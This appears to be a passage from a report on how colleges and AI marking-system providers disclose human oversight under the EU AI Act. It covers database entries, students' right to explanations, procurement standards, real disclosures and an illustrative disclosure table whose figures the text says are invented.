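Anyone will be able to read the entries for education systems, because the European Commission's *Article 71* requires this part of the database to be public and machine-readable. Under *Annex VIII*, a provider's entry includes the electronic instructions for use and a short description of the data the system uses and how it works. Parents, journalists and rival companies can therefore read the same description of human oversight that the college received.

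A public college must publish summaries of its impact assessments, including the data protection assessment where one is required. A private college has no such duty unless it acts on behalf of a public authority, even if it had to carry out the same fundamental rights assessment. A public and a private college could therefore use the same marking system under similar duties, but people would see summaries only from the public college.

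A college probably has no high-risk system to register or explain before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the classification rules. The articles on registration and explanations are outside those sections and seem to have applied since August 2026, but they depend on the postponed classification rules.

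### What a provider must keep when it claims an exemption

A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must document its reasons and register the system before selling it. The European Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council kept it and reduced the information required.

The public entry now lists the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. The amendment removed the original Act's requirement for a short summary of the reasons. Someone who looks up a marking aid may learn that its provider considers it a "preparatory task", but not why. National authorities can request the full assessment, but buyers have no right to it under the Act.

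Buyers can still make it a condition of the contract, and they have good reason to, because FRA found that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Even the short entry can expose a weak claim, for example if the stated purpose involves profiling students, which rules out an exemption.

A missing entry is harder to interpret. The provider may have failed to register, or it may believe that its product is outside the high-risk list and so does not need to be registered, as is often the case with practice apps. The buyer should ask which explanation applies and get the answer in writing.

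If a system is exempt from high-risk status, the college doesn't have to notify students under Article 26, and students have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Other laws may still require similar notices or explanations.

### Explaining one student's grade

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed course could qualify, but a low mark on a practice quiz almost certainly wouldn't.

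The student can ask the college what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She doesn't have to go to the provider. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual on this right, points out that Article 86 doesn't give detailed instructions on how to comply. For a grade, a good explanation might be:

> Your teacher read both essays and gave you a C before she saw the system's proposal, which was a B. Because the grades differed, a second teacher read the essays without seeing either grade and also gave a C. Both teachers found that your second essay described the two poems without making the comparison the task required.

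This explains the system's role without describing its software. The college can write this explanation only if it recorded who marked first and what each person saw, because it can't work out either from the final grade alone.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If a grade is solely automated, the GDPR entitles the student to information about the logic involved. Article 86 therefore seems most useful when a teacher made a real decision with the system's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions usually don't cover. Where the two rights overlap, a student doesn't need to know which one she is using, and a sensible college would answer her request either way.

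According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, students and anyone else with grounds to believe the college has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or the college where necessary. These bodies can see much more than the public can, but probably only after somebody has raised a concern.

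### What buyers ask for elsewhere

England's Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges. The version in its *Generative AI* (2026) has 11 groups of standards, including filtering, security, governance, and design and testing. *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, a briefing by the law firm Stone King, describes several standards that the department added in January 2026. These address learners who let AI do their thinking, become dependent on it or use it while in distress.

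These are sensible things to ask about a chatbot for 13-year-olds. But none of the 11 headings mentions marking or human oversight, although those on governance and on monitoring and reporting come close. A school buying a marking tool can't assume that a product that meets the standards also has a workable way to review marks, so it needs to ask about that separately.

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes much closer to covering the seven items. It is a template that central government departments and some other public bodies use to publish records of their algorithmic tools. It covers how a tool fits into a decision, what information it gives staff, how often they use it, what people decide or review, what training they need and how the public can appeal. Schools and exam boards generally don't have to complete one, but they could copy its headings. They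 would need to add how long reviewers have for each case and how often reviewers change the result.

American universities often send suppliers the HECVAT, a shared questionnaire that is mainly about security and has included AI questions since its fourth version. 1EdTech, a membership body for education technology, has a rubric that suppliers can use to describe how their generative AI handles data. Buyers can learn more from both about where a student's essay is sent than about who grades it. Many HECVAT questions also call for a yes or no answer, which works better for encryption than for oversight. For example, a supplier whose customers approve 6,000 marks with one click could truthfully answer yes when asked whether a person approves them.

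The better question to put to a supplier is "For each mark that counts towards a grade, who decides it, what does that person see first, and how many minutes did this take in your last trial?" A supplier that has designed its review process carefully should be able to answer within a day.

Public buyers can make some of these answers enforceable by attaching the EU's model clauses for buying AI to their contracts. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into the supplier's promises to the buyer. It also covers audits and the supplier's help in explaining individual decisions. That help is valuable because a student's claim to an explanation under Article 86 is against the college, which may not know why the system proposed a B. Buyers should check that the version they use matches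 the amended Act.

The clauses don't cover the details of a writing course. The college would need to add, for example, that the system must hide its proposed grade until the teacher has saved hers, and that the supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the model. It could also require the supplier to provide the assessment behind any exemption. Eduverse expects procurement questionnaires to cover the fundamental rights impact assessment too, which makes sense because a college can't complete that assessment without the supplier's information.

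### Three real disclosures

Oak National Academy, a public body that produces free teaching resources in England, describes the governance of its AI lesson assistant, Aila, in *AI in education*. Oak says that "Teachers can submit any safety issues, concerns or feedback about Aila" to trained specialists, and that Oak itself is accountable. This explains well where a complaint goes and who is responsible. Oak's promise to "continually review" its safety approach is less useful, because a school can't judge from it how often anyone checks a lesson for factual errors. This gap is less serious in a lesson-planning tool than in a marking tool, because the teacher can correct the lesson before using it.

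In a blog post, Teachmate, which sells AI tools to schools, says its product complies with the Department for Education's updated standards and explains how it meets the four new ones. This is more informative than a badge because a school can compare the explanation with the standard. But the assessment is the company's own. Its chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department to develop the standards, so they probably understand them well, though that doesn't replace an outside check. A school would also need other evidence about marking, because the new standards aren't meant to assess it.

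Texas has published by far the most about its scoring. A buyer could use its documents to work through nearly all seven items on the list, from what the human scorers see to what happens when a district asks for a rescore.

The disclosure still has weaknesses. The company that built the engine wrote the evaluation, and the most useful figures are in technical documents that few parents will open. Even so, those figures let outsiders check the state's claim about human judgement, which neither of the other two disclosures would allow.

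### Gaming, trade secrets and unread documents

Disclosing a scoring rule can help people game it. A student who knows that Texas gives zero to essays with at least 80% copied text could copy 79%. But a statement about human oversight doesn't need to include such thresholds, and students can't exploit knowing that a teacher reads every essay.

Some details of oversight should stay private. Examiners who know which scripts contain planted errors will find them all, and a student who knows which answers the system sends for human review may try to avoid it. A college can publish how many scripts people review without revealing how it selects them.

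The instructions for use are more of a problem, because the Act makes them public. If a provider knows that its system gives long essays too many marks, it has to say so in the instructions, as a circumstance that affects accuracy, and students can then look it up. The Act keeps instructions for law enforcement and migration systems out of the public database, but not those for exam systems.

That is a real drawback, but secrecy probably wouldn't protect the exam for long. Private tutors who prepare hundreds of candidates would soon notice that padding raises grades, and students without tutors would be the last to find out. The better solution is to correct the fault. Until the provider does, a teacher who marks the essay before she sees the system's grade removes most of the reward for padding.

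Providers have legitimate secrets, such as their prompts and training data, but the seven items reveal little about them. The time a teacher has for each essay is a fact about the college. Error rates may embarrass a provider, but Article 13 already requires accuracy figures. The Act protects trade secrets when a provider has to help another organisation that has become the provider of a modified system, but Article 13 contains no similar protection. If a student asks why she failed and the provider refuses on confidentiality grounds to explain the system's part, the college can't fully meet its duty to explain. The contract should settle in advance what the provider will disclose in such cases.

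Many of these documents will probably go unread. A head of department choosing between three products doesn't have time for three sets of technical instructions, and students rarely read course handbooks closely. That is a good reason to provide a one-page statement with numbers in it. Publishing the longer documents can still be worthwhile, even if only one interested reader uses them. For example, a teachers' union could download the database entries for every marking system and compare what they require of teachers.

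A buyer can also hold a provider to a promise in the contract, and providers that give authorities misleading information risk fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A false claim that teachers mark every essay blind would be difficult to defend, but "a human is in the loop" is so vague that it is rarely false.

### A model disclosure for an AI-assisted writing course

These examples use the writing course described earlier, with 600 students, ten weekly practice tasks and a final grade based on two essays. All the figures are invented.

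The provider writes the buyer's version before the sale, so the results in it come from a trial elsewhere. The version here covers the final grade, which needs the most oversight.

| Item | Statement for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Step | The system proposes a final grade. A teacher decides it. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act. |
| Reviewer | A teacher of the subject, after three hours of training on the system |
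| What she sees | Both essays and the mark scheme. The proposed grade stays hidden until she saves her own. |
| Workload | 15 minutes per essay. For 600 students, allow 300 hours, plus about 66 hours for second readings. |
| What she may change | Any grade or comment, without permission. The college can switch the system off at any time. |
| Trial results | With 900 students at four colleges, the proposed grade matched the teacher's for 78%. It was too high for 13% and too low for 9%. For students writing in a second language, it matched for 69%. |
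| Effect of review | A second teacher read the work whenever the grades differed. This changed the first teacher's grade for 5% of students. |
| Known weakness | The system gives long essays too much credit. |
| Appeal | A teacher who has not read the essays marks them again without seeing any earlier grade. |

A buyer can see from the workload that the system won't save much marking time. The provider may not want to advertise this, but a college that learns it only after signing may be tempted to shorten the review. Calling a proposed grade "too high" assumes the teacher's grade was right, so a careful buyer would ask how the trial checked her grades.

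The college writes the regulator's version after the course, when it knows what its teachers did. It can use the same information to update its impact assessment. The Act doesn't require a routine report of all these results, but an authority investigating a complaint would probably ask for many of them.

| Item | Statement for the regulator |
|---|---|
| Status | High-risk under point 3(b) of Annex III, with no exemption claimed. The entry in the EU database gives the system's name and version. |
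| Person responsible | The head of English, who can suspend the system without approval |
| Reviewers | 12 English teachers, all trained before the course. The college keeps their names and training records. |
| Final grades | Teachers decided all 600 before seeing the proposals and spent 300 hours on 1,200 essays. |
| Second readings | The proposal differed for 126 students. A second reading raised the teacher's grade for 18 of them and lowered it for 13. |
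| Blind check | Another teacher re-marked the work of 60 randomly chosen students whose teacher and proposal had agreed. She gave a different grade to seven. |
| Weekly marks | Of 6,000 marks, teachers checked 350 at random and found six wrong. These marks do not count towards grades. |
| Risk flags | Tutors looked into all 70 flags. They also phoned 20 unflagged students, one of whom needed help. |
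| Appeals | 14 students appealed. A teacher who had not read their work raised four grades. |
| Incidents | In week six the system marked 40 practice tasks with an old mark scheme. The college stopped it, told the provider and had teachers re-mark all 40. |

The seven essays that received a different grade in the blind check are probably the least flattering figure in the statement. That figure is also among the most useful, because the teacher and the system had agreed on all seven, so the rule for second readings would never have sent them to another teacher. The regulator can ask whether the teacher and the system made the same mistake or whether these were borderline essays on which any two teachers might disagree. The college can find out by having a third teacher read them.
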